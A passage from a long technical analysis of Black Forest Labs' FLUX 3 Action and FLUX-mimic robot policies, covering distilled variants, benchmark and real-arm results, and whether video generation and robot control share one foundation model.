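Black Forest Labs offers a base model and two faster, distilled versions. Distillation trains a copy of a model to reproduce the original's results with less computation.

The first removes the extra computation that guidance requires. Guidance is a technique that makes a model follow its instruction more closely. It usually runs the network twice at each denoising step, once with the instruction and once without it, and exaggerates the difference. Suppose the predicted direction for one number is −1.2 with the instruction and −1.0 without it. The instruction contributes −0.2, and doubling that gives −1.0 + 2 × (−0.2) = −1.4. The guidance-distilled version learns to predict −1.4 directly, so it needs one pass per step. According to Le Fil IA, it is 1.8 to 2 times as fast as the base model and scores slightly higher.

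The second version also reduces denoising to a single step. It uses step distillation, which trains the copy to produce in one step a result like the one the original reaches in many. Running the original network for only one step would give a blurred average of the possible futures, as in the earlier example of the obstacle. Step distillation is harder for robot models than for image generators because, as Akbari and colleagues explain, standard methods fail when a model generates video and actions together.

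Black Forest Labs measured the following on Nvidia's B200, a datacenter graphics card. π0.5 used 16-bit numbers and the other models used the more compact 8-bit format:

| Model | Success rate | Computing time per second of movement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Action, guidance-distilled | 42.2% | 48 ms |
| FLUX 3 Action, single-step | 37.9% | 15 ms |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 36.8% | 150 ms |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 32 ms |

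The leaderboard lists the 42.9% score under FLUX 3 Action without specifying a version. The most likely source is the guidance-distilled version, which averaged 42.2% in the company's own tests. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is within the standard error of about 1.4 points for 1,200 attempts. The base model had a similar score, so it could also be the source.

The single-step version is faster but scores about four points lower. Black Forest Labs says it "outperforms every other open policy on RoboLab", based on a score of 38.3% against 36.8% for Cosmos 3 Nano. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size about 30% of the time, mainly because Cosmos 3 Nano's score comes from a single set of 1,200 attempts. The two seem about equally successful, but the single-step version needs only a tenth of the computing time.

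FLUX 3 Action's speed advantage over π0.5 depends on how often the robot requests a new prediction. The single-step version takes about 32 milliseconds to predict 2.13 seconds of movement, or 15 milliseconds per second of movement. π0.5 also takes 32 milliseconds, but predicts only one second. If the robot carries out each prediction in full, FLUX 3 Action therefore needs about half the computing time, but the camera images behind each prediction are more than two seconds old by the time the robot finishes it. If the robot requests a new prediction every second, the two models need the same computing time. Black Forest Labs notes that the advantage does not apply to the delay of a single prediction.

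### The leaderboard in December

When Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3 Action, it had the highest score on the leaderboard. By 5 December 2026, it had fallen to a tie for sixth place:

| Place | Policy | Type | Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMP1 | Language model agent | Not listed | 86.0% |
| 2 | SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language model agent | Not listed | 57.1% |
| 3 | Lakeside | Listed as "LWM" | 5 billion | 51.0% |
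| 4 | BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 8 billion | 49.2% |
| 5 | Praxis-1 | WAM | 27.3 billion | 46.2% |
| 6 (tie) | FLUX 3 Action | WAM | 7 billion | 42.9% |
| 6 (tie) | Cosmic | Motion planner with AI models | About 350 million | 42.3% |
| 8 | Cosmos 3 Nano | WAM | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| 11 (tie) | π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |

AMP1 and Lakeside had 25 attempts per task, so their scores are more precise. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

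FLUX 3 Action no longer has the top score among models with downloadable weights either, because Runway's Praxis-1 has passed it. However, Praxis-1 has almost four times as many parameters, and the difference in their scores could still be due to chance.

The new ranking weakens the idea that video prediction is the best basis for a robot policy. BiMind v0.5, a VLA, ranks above every model listed as a WAM. Cosmic matches FLUX 3 Action with a twentieth of the parameters, although it also receives depth measurements, which FLUX 3 Action does not. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter video-based model, scores 25.7%, slightly below π0.5. The training data and the rest of the system evidently matter at least as much as the type of backbone.

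Black Forest Labs' own experiments suggest that language model agents can control robots well. Le Fil IA reports that GPT-6 Astra, a reasoning model from OpenAI, completed 100% of the test episodes when it controlled the robot alone at its highest effort setting. Each success cost $13.47 and took more than 16 minutes. When Astra ran at low effort and the video-based FLUX 3 Action handled the movements, they completed 90% of the episodes, at $8.77 and eight minutes per success. That is about 54% more successes per dollar, the figure Black Forest Labs advertises. Both setups are far too slow and expensive for a production line that delivers a part every minute.

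### The test on a real arm

Positronic Robotics tested three of the models on a real robot arm, with 30 attempts each. FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. These figures come second-hand from Le Fil IA's summary of the MarkTechPost article, which describes the evaluation as blind but does not name the task.

Positronic described its usual method in *Introducing PhAIL*, a March 2026 page about its robot benchmark, published six months before the release of FLUX 3 Action. A computer switches between the models at random, and the operator does not know which one is running. The robot has 30 seconds to move each item. The operator counts the successes and stops the robot if it does something unsafe. Positronic records video and robot data from every run so that others can check the result. The hardware is a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper in the DROID configuration.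 If Positronic tested FLUX 3 Action the same way, its test had safeguards that Chisari and colleagues do not mention in describing theirs.

FLUX 3 Action's lead over π0.5 is too large to be luck, since two equally good policies would show a gap that big in fewer than one in 10,000 such tests. Its lead over Cosmos 3 Nano is only one successful attempt. The test therefore confirms the gap found in simulation only for π0.5, though Le Fil IA makes the claim without that limit.

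The success rate was also more than twice as high on the real arm as in simulation. The real task was probably easier than the average RoboLab task. PhAIL's robot repeatedly moves items between containers, and Positronic has published recordings of this work for fine-tuning models. A policy that succeeds 93% of the time on one task like this may still fail most of the time on a varied set of instructions.

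There is broader evidence that RoboLab ranks policies in roughly the right order. NVIDIA reports that its results correlate strongly with those of *RoboArena* (2025), in which evaluators at seven academic institutions made more than 600 pairwise comparisons of policies on real DROID arms. The evaluators chose their own tasks and did not know which policies they were comparing. But success rates can differ even when rankings are similar, so FLUX 3 Action's 42.9% in RoboLab does not predict how often it would succeed at a given real task.

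### What other people can do with the weights

FLUX 3 Action needs 32 GB of memory with 16-bit numbers or 24 GB with 8-bit ones, according to Le Fil IA. The 8-bit version fits on an RTX 5090, the desktop card that also runs FLUX-mimic's backbone and that Black Forest Labs includes in its speed tests. Nvidia's leaderboard lists 69 GiB for the same model. The weights take up only about 14 GB at 16 bits, so much of the difference may come from how each team set up its software.

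FLUX 3 Action has the same licence as Black Forest Labs' image model FLUX 3 Image Klein, the FLUX Kommunity License, which is non-commercial according to Le Fil IA. A university lab can therefore experiment with the model, but a carmaker would presumably need a separate agreement to use it in production. NVIDIA released Cosmos 3 under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence, which permits commercial use. For a factory without a separate agreement, this difference in licensing could matter more than six percentage points on a benchmark.

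A lab with a suitable graphics card can repeat the RoboLab tests in simulation, and one with a DROID arm can try the model on real objects. To use the model on another type of robot, a lab has to record demonstrations and fine-tune the model on them. The lab could then repeat the data-budget experiment with FLUX 3 Action, Cosmos 3 Nano and π0.5 to test independently whether a FLUX 3 backbone reduces the number of demonstrations a robot needs.

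The weights cannot be used to check mimic's results. FLUX-mimic has a different action decoder, and most of its published success rates depend on mimic's hands and industrial recordings. Measuring how much those recordings contribute would mean retraining FLUX 3 without them, which would require Black Forest Labs' video collection and computing budget. The recordings may also have influenced FLUX 3 Action, because they were part of FLUX 3's pretraining data. To test the model on unfamiliar work, an outside lab would therefore need parts that differ from the cables, foam covers and control units in mimic's footage.

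## Do content creation and robot control share one model?

FLUX-mimic and FLUX 3 Action both come from the model that Black Forest Labs sells for making videos. In its post on FLUX-mimic, Black Forest Labs draws a general conclusion from this: "Video generation and action prediction don't need separate foundations." The argument has four steps:

1. A model can generate convincing video only if it has learned how things move and touch.
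2. A robot controller can read that knowledge from the model's features.
3. Learning to predict actions does not permanently lower the quality of the video.
4. One foundation therefore serves both uses.

Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a network might encode a lot about physics in a form that a decoder can't use. A company might also get good video and good robot control from one training run but still have to release two different models.

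### Does convincing video require physics?

Black Forest Labs reasons that errors in contact, motion or weight look wrong, so a good video model must avoid them. This reasoning applies best to large errors. A viewer will notice a cup that falls upwards, but probably not a foam cover that springs back 10% too slowly.

Small details also have little effect on the training error. At the compression rates of the Self-Flow experiments, four frames of 720p video become 3,600 tokens, and a plug tip that fills 32 × 32 pixels takes up four of them. Because the error is an average over all tokens, the plug tip accounts for about 0.1% of it, although a robot's success may depend on it.

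A video generator must also be able to show physically impossible things, such as a floating teacup, when a customer asks for them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Video, Part 1* (2026) advertises animation and videos that look "playful, nostalgic, or strange". The network can probably distinguish cartoons from factory camera footage, but it uses some of its capacity for cartoon movement, lettering and lip-syncing, which a factory robot does not need.

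Physics-IQ is a benchmark that tests how well video models predict physical events. Researchers at the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and at Google DeepMind filmed real experiments with solids, fluids, light, heat and magnets. The benchmark has 396 videos, according to INSAIT's *New Benchmark “Physics-IQ” Challenges AI Video Models’ Understanding of the Physical World*. A model receives the beginning of a video and generates the rest. Software then marks the moving pixels in the real and generated videos and compares where, when and how much movement occurs. The team filmed each experiment twice because real events never repeat exactly. The difference between the two recordings defines a perfect score.

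A model could do very well on this measure without being accurate enough for insertion. For example, if a moving part covers a square of 100 × 100 pixels and the model puts it two pixels too far to the right, the real and generated squares overlap in 9,800 pixels and together cover 10,200, so they match by 96%. If a pixel corresponds to half a millimetre, the part is one millimetre off, which is enough to miss a tight socket.

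The first models the team tested included OpenAI's Sora and systems from Runway and Pika. The project page, *Physics IQ Benchmark*, calls their physical understanding "severely limited" and concludes that "visual realism does not imply physical understanding." The models tended to do better with fluids than with solid objects, which matter more for fitting control units into fixtures.

Video models have improved a great deal since then, and FLUX 3 took first place on Physics-IQ in October 2026. This supports Black Forest Labs' argument, because a model that people use to make videos was also the best at predicting physical events. But the ranking only compares FLUX 3 with the other models on the list. A narrow lead may also not mean much, because Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* and found shortcomings, for which they proposed three solutions.

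### What video leaves out

A model that learns only by watching can't try things out. *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles* (2026), the published paper on Physics-IQ, contrasts such models with children, who learn cause and effect by playing with toys. In most footage of doors, for example, a hand reaches for the handle and the door opens. A model could learn to predict this without learning that turning the handle releases the latch. Its clips would still be convincing, but a robot that relied on the model might pull on the handle without turning it.

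Robot demonstrations help with this because they record each command along with its effect. But they contain relatively few mistakes, so they show less about what happens when a robot does the wrong thing.

Video also doesn't directly show force or touch. Two boxes that look identical can have very different weights. A snap fit that has locked may look the same as one that is half a millimetre short, and a rubber seal can lie in its channel without being pressed in firmly. Black Forest Labs acknowledges the general problem in its FLUX 3 launch post, which describes images, video and sound as records of one reality that each lose some information.

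Sound could fill some of these gaps, since a snap fit often clicks when it locks. FLUX 3's training included sound, but the published descriptions of FLUX-mimic list only camera images, the robot's position and a written instruction as inputs. Cameras are evidently enough for many tasks, since the policy often succeeds at them, but they are less likely to be enough when a task requires the right amount of pressure and that pressure leaves no visible sign.

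### Does better video prediction help robots?

Physics-IQ does not involve robots, so a high score on it is only indirect evidence. A September 2026 study by the robotics company Rhoda AI addresses the connection more directly, relating how well a model predicts web video to its success on a factory task. If Black Forest Labs' argument is right, the two should be related. However, a model that predicts video better may also be larger or have trained for longer, and either could improve robot control too.

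Runway, which also makes video generators, has used one of its video-based world models to simulate robots. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the simulated and real-world results of robot policies. The model must therefore predict the outcomes of many actions well enough to distinguish good policies from bad ones. The simulated success rates could still be wrong, because the correlation would be perfect even if the simulation overstated every policy's rate by 20 percentage points.

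*XPACE* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that training on video helps with control. The researchers saved five copies of a video model, one before extra training on video with no recorded actions and the others after an eighth, a quarter, half and all of that training. They gave each copy a new action network with the same starting weights, then trained all five in the same way. Every copy with extra video training predicted recorded actions more accurately than the copy without it. The copies differed only in the amount of extra video training, so that training explains the improvement. But the experiment did not measure how often a robot succeeded, and a policy with a small average error can still close the gripper at the wrong moment.

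### Runway's evidence from Praxis-1

Runway makes much the same argument as Black Forest Labs. Its robot model, Praxis-1, uses the same large-scale video pretraining as the company's world models. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) says the model predicts video and actions together.

Runway also tested whether the pretraining video has to show robots. It pretrained one policy on ordinary web video and another on video of robots steered by people, then fine-tuned both. The final placement error was 16.1 centimetres with web video and 16.0 with robot video, a difference well within the margin of error. If this holds more generally, a company with a large collection of web video has a big advantage in robotics.

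But the errors are large. *Runway Praxis-1* (2026), a post on the PyTorch Korea forum, gives the error as about 18 centimetres with 10 hours of pretraining video and about 16 with 1,000 hours, estimated from Runway's chart. A hundred times as much video reduced the error by only about 2 centimetres. If each further tenfold increase reduced the error by another centimetre, ten million hours would still leave an error of 12 centimetres. This is a crude extrapolation from a small experiment, but it suggests that a factory robot also needs good demonstrations to reach millimetre precision. Two kinds of video equally useful for rough placement may also differ in value for precise work.

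The finished Praxis-1 adapts well to new robots. Runway fine-tuned it for the robot in Google's RT-1 dataset, which was missing from its earlier training data, and it then succeeded in 80.0% of trials in the SIMPLER simulator. The original RT-1 policy succeeded in 52.4%, but it dates from 2022, so it is a fairly weak baseline.

A test by Runway's partner Noble Machines is closer to factory work. After 30 minutes of examples, a robot cleared an untidy pile of planks in six of ten attempts, according to *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* (O'Shei, 2026), which summarises a report from the trade publication The Robot Report. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. mimic also advertises 30 minutes of training data for some tasks, but gives no success rate.

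### Learning from video or generating it

In the Fast-WAM experiments, Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of video prediction during training separately from its effect while the robot works. Leaving it out of training lowered the success rate much more than skipping it on the robot. On this evidence, a robot needs a network trained to predict video, but it doesn't need a working video generator.

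Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, found an important exception. They trained policies on DROID and tested them on tasks and in environments that were not in the training data. The three policies with a video backbone all used Wan2.2 and an action network of the same size:

| Policy | What the action network receives | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | Features of the current image | 9.2% | 13.3% |
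| IDM | Features of a generated future | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM | Features from one pass of a model trained to shorten the generation | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| π0.5 | Features from an image-and-text backbone | 65.0% | Not tested |

On the standard LIBERO tasks, which closely match the training data, Fast-WAM was only about one percentage point behind IDM. The large gap appeared in unfamiliar surroundings. Fast-WAM sometimes handled the wrong object or did not try again after failing to grasp the right one.

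The video model could predict plausible futures in these unfamiliar places, and IDM succeeded by using those predictions. Fast-WAM started from the same pretrained model, but its action network could not extract enough of the model's knowledge from the features of the current image. This shows that predicting video well is a separate requirement from having features that an action network can use.

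FLUX-mimic falls between Fast-WAM and IDM because its backbone takes one step from random noise towards a future video. Kapoor and colleagues tried a similar shortcut with an ordinary video model, and the action network learned the DROID demonstrations much less well than IDM's did. They give two reasons:

- After a single step, the model has not settled on one future, so its features reflect a blend of several.
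- The random noise may lead to a different future from the one in the demonstration. The action network then has to match the operator's movements to features that may belong to another way of doing the task.

iWAM solves both problems. During training, it works backwards from the real future to the noise that would have produced it. It also trains the video model to cover many small steps in one large one. The robot then needs only one pass through the backbone, and the team measured about a sixth of IDM's computing time.

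The problem may be less serious for FLUX-mimic. It is trained on video with many levels of noise, and at the lower levels the backbone's input still shows part of the real future. The decoder therefore often learns from features that match the operator's movements. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the one-step shortcut did about as well as IDM on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions and instructions in LIBERO.

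On the robot, however, FLUX-mimic always starts from pure noise, and mimic ran its detailed tests in one uniform cell, on tasks from the training data. Fast-WAM also did well under familiar conditions. Results from an unfamiliar factory would be much better evidence of how much of FLUX 3's knowledge reaches the robot.

### The 3,500-step training run

Black Forest Labs bases its claim about video quality on one large training run, in which it added action prediction to the training of a model that could already generate video. People rated the model's videos, including some generated from text alone and some from a starting image. The ratings at first fell by up to 10%, but after 3,500 training steps the videos were as good as before, and the model could also predict actions.

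The company had expected a short dip while the network learned how actions relate to what it had learned before. Neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, but the recovery shows that video ratings do not have to stay lower after a model has learned to predict actions.

But the published account leaves out several things that matter for the larger claim:

- **The quality of the actions.** The company gives no error or success rate for the actions in this run. A model that learned to predict them badly could also have recovered its video quality.
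- **A comparison without actions.** The model might have improved if it had spent the same 3,500 steps on video alone. If its ratings would have risen by 3%, returning to the old level would mean that adding actions still cost 3%.
- **Any benefit to the video.** If actions are another view of the same reality, learning them might be expected to improve the video. The company reports a recovery but no improvement, which suggests that the two abilities can coexist, not that they help each other.
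- **The ratings themselves.** The chart sets each type of video to its own starting quality, and the post does not say how many people rated the videos or how much their ratings varied.

The run also tested only whether learning actions harms video generation, not whether the demands of content creation harm robot control. A backbone trained only on realistic footage might control a robot equally well with fewer layers, and so run faster.

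Comparing three copies of the same video model would answer most of these questions. One copy would continue training on video alone, another would train only on video and action data from people and robots at work, and a third would train on both kinds of data. Black Forest Labs could then measure each copy's video quality and its success rate on a real robot.

### Three meanings of "one model"

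FLUX-mimic and FLUX 3 Action both fit the phrase "one foundation", but the phrase "one model" can mean any of the following:

- The products start from the same pretraining.
- They have the same architecture, meaning the same design of network, but their weights may differ.
- One set of weights both makes videos for customers and controls robots.

| Product | Same pretraining | Same architecture | Same weights |
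|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX 3 Video | Yes | Yes | It sets the standard for comparison, as the version that customers use |
| FLUX-mimic | Yes, from an early version of FLUX 3 | In part, because mimic adds a separate action decoder | No, because mimic fine-tunes the backbone for each robot |
| FLUX 3 Action | Yes, followed by training on video with actions | Largely, because one network predicts video and actions | No, because it is a separate model with 7 billion parameters |

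The claim of a shared foundation therefore holds for pretraining. It holds only partly for the architecture, and not for the weights in use.

The July test with a frozen backbone came closest to sharing weights, since the decoder worked with an unchanged FLUX 3. But mimic got its best results by fine-tuning the backbone, and it had an early version of FLUX 3. Black Forest Labs reported in August that the model's video abilities had "progressed further" since the launch announcement, so even a frozen FLUX-mimic backbone might have different weights from the video model that customers use.

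The model from the 3,500-step run used one set of weights for both video and actions. Black Forest Labs has not said whether that model became FLUX 3 Video, FLUX 3 Action or neither. The company's press release, *Black Forest Labs Unveils FLUX 3* (2026), lists action prediction among the things FLUX 3 learned jointly, but its launch post lists only images, video and sound. This is most likely because actions were added later in training, as they were in the 3,500-step run.

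Other companies also share the pretraining and then make separate robot models. Praxis-1 is a separate model from Runway's video generators. NVIDIA trained Cosmos 3 on 767 million images, 348 million videos and 8 million action samples, then made robot policies from two sizes of the model. The policies keep Cosmos 3's full architecture but have their own weights.

### Why the difference matters

Sharing the pretraining saves the most money. Black Forest Labs can spread the cost of training on video over customers who make videos and customers who run robots. If, for example, pretraining cost €100 million and adapting the model to each use cost €5 million, two separate models would cost €210 million, while two that shared their pretraining would cost €110 million. A company that makes only robots would have to pay for all the pretraining itself or build on someone else's video model.

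Because the weights are separate, improving the video model does not automatically improve the robot. mimic would have to fine-tune the new backbone, retrain the decoder and repeat its tests. This may suit factory operators, who need a robot to behave the same way every day and wouldn't want an update for video customers to change its failure rate.

The products are also developing at different speeds. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) announced a new version of the image model on 3 December. The new version generates and edits images in about three seconds, and outside rankings place it 14 places above FLUX 3 Image. These improvements are useful for advertising and online shops, but there's no reason to expect them to help a robot hold a cable.

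Black Forest Labs uses the idea of sharing loosely. It says that the smaller image model, FLUX 3 Image Klein, "builds on FLUX 3's shared learnings across images ...", but Klein has its own downloadable weights, so customers can change it without affecting any other FLUX model.

Video production and robot control also make different demands on the network. FLUX 3 Video generates up to 20 seconds of high-resolution video with sound, and customers can wait for it. FLUX-mimic predicts 1.6 seconds of future video, stops after one denoising step and must finish within a fraction of a second. These differences will tend to make the two products diverge further, even if they still share their pretraining.

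### The robot footage in FLUX 3

Black Forest Labs built FLUX 3 for both content creation and robot control. The company says it included footage of people and robots handling objects in the training data so that the model would be ready to serve as a backbone for robot controllers.

If FLUX 3 trained on 300,000 hours of handling footage and 30 million hours of general video, the handling footage made up about 1% of the total. That is still about a thousand times the 296 hours that Chisari and colleagues recorded.

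The footage is consistent with the claim that one foundation can serve both uses, since a company can design a foundation for two purposes from the start. But the footage weakens the idea that FLUX 3 learned what a robot needs just by learning to make convincing videos, because the 1% that shows hands and grippers at work could account for a large part of the model's usefulness to robots.

Runway's comparison of web video and robot video suggests that general footage might have been enough. But that test used at most 1,000 hours and measured placement to within several centimetres, so it can't show whether footage of hands fitting small parts together helps with the last few millimetres.

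The handling footage may also have improved video generation, since hands that grip and turn things are hard to generate convincingly. If so, that would be good evidence for a shared foundation, because data chosen for robots would have improved content creation. Black Forest Labs has not published a comparison of video quality with and without this footage.

### The case for other backbones

A VLA may be able to learn from robot demonstrations whatever a network learns about physics from video prediction. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), experiments that removed parts of π0.5's training data showed that data from other robots improved its performance and web data helped it with unfamiliar objects.

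Results on RoboTwin 2.0, the simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, show that the best VLAs can compete with policies built on video models. The figure for LingBot-VLA comes from *LAPT-Scale* (2026) and the others from Yuan and colleagues:

| Policy | Type of backbone | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Video | 92.2% |
| Fast-WAM | Video | 91.8% |
| Motus | Video | 87.8% |
| LingBot-VLA | Images and text | 87.7% |
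| π0.5 | Images and text | 79.8% |
| Motus without robot pretraining | Video | 77.3% |

LingBot-VLA performs about as well as Motus and much better than π0.5, so beating π0.5 does not prove that video backbones are better than VLAs in general. FLUX-mimic's published tests have the same limitation because π0.5 is the only VLA they include, and FLUX-mimic only tied with it on the robot with grippers.

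The table also shows that pretraining on robot data raised Motus from 77.3% to 87.8%, a slightly larger gain than Fast-WAM got from learning to predict video. In the real-world towel-folding test, π0.5 with its robot pretraining beat every version of Fast-WAM, but without that pretraining it did much worse than the versions that had learned to predict video. Video and robot data can therefore partly replace each other.

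Two results favour video backbones. Fast-WAM reached 91.8% without any robot pretraining, higher than either VLA in the table. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests in unfamiliar environments, the policy that generated a future video succeeded far more often than π0.5. A factory that often introduces new parts would benefit from a robot that copes well with unfamiliar conditions. But on RoboLab-120, which also tests policies outside their training conditions, a VLA called BiMind v0.5 ranks above every model listed as a WAM.

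General conclusions are hard to draw from these comparisons because the policies differ in many ways. *OpenWAM* (2026) points out that new systems often change the video model, the training method and the way the robot uses the predictions all at once. It offers a common framework that lets researchers change one part at a time. But the framework always starts from a video model, so it can't show whether an image-and-text model would do as well with the same robot data.

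A robot policy can also learn from video without anyone training a network to generate it. *LAPT-Scale* used a separate model to infer a simple code for the movement in each part of a video, such as a hand moving forward and closing. It then pretrained a policy to predict these codes from 5,100 hours of video of people, before teaching it to control a particular robot. The finished policy reached 90.0% in the easy version of RoboTwin and 89.3% in the hard one, slightly better than Motus and LingBot-VLA. A robotics company can therefore get some of the benefit of video without owning a video generator, in which case content creation and robot control would share a source of data but not a model.
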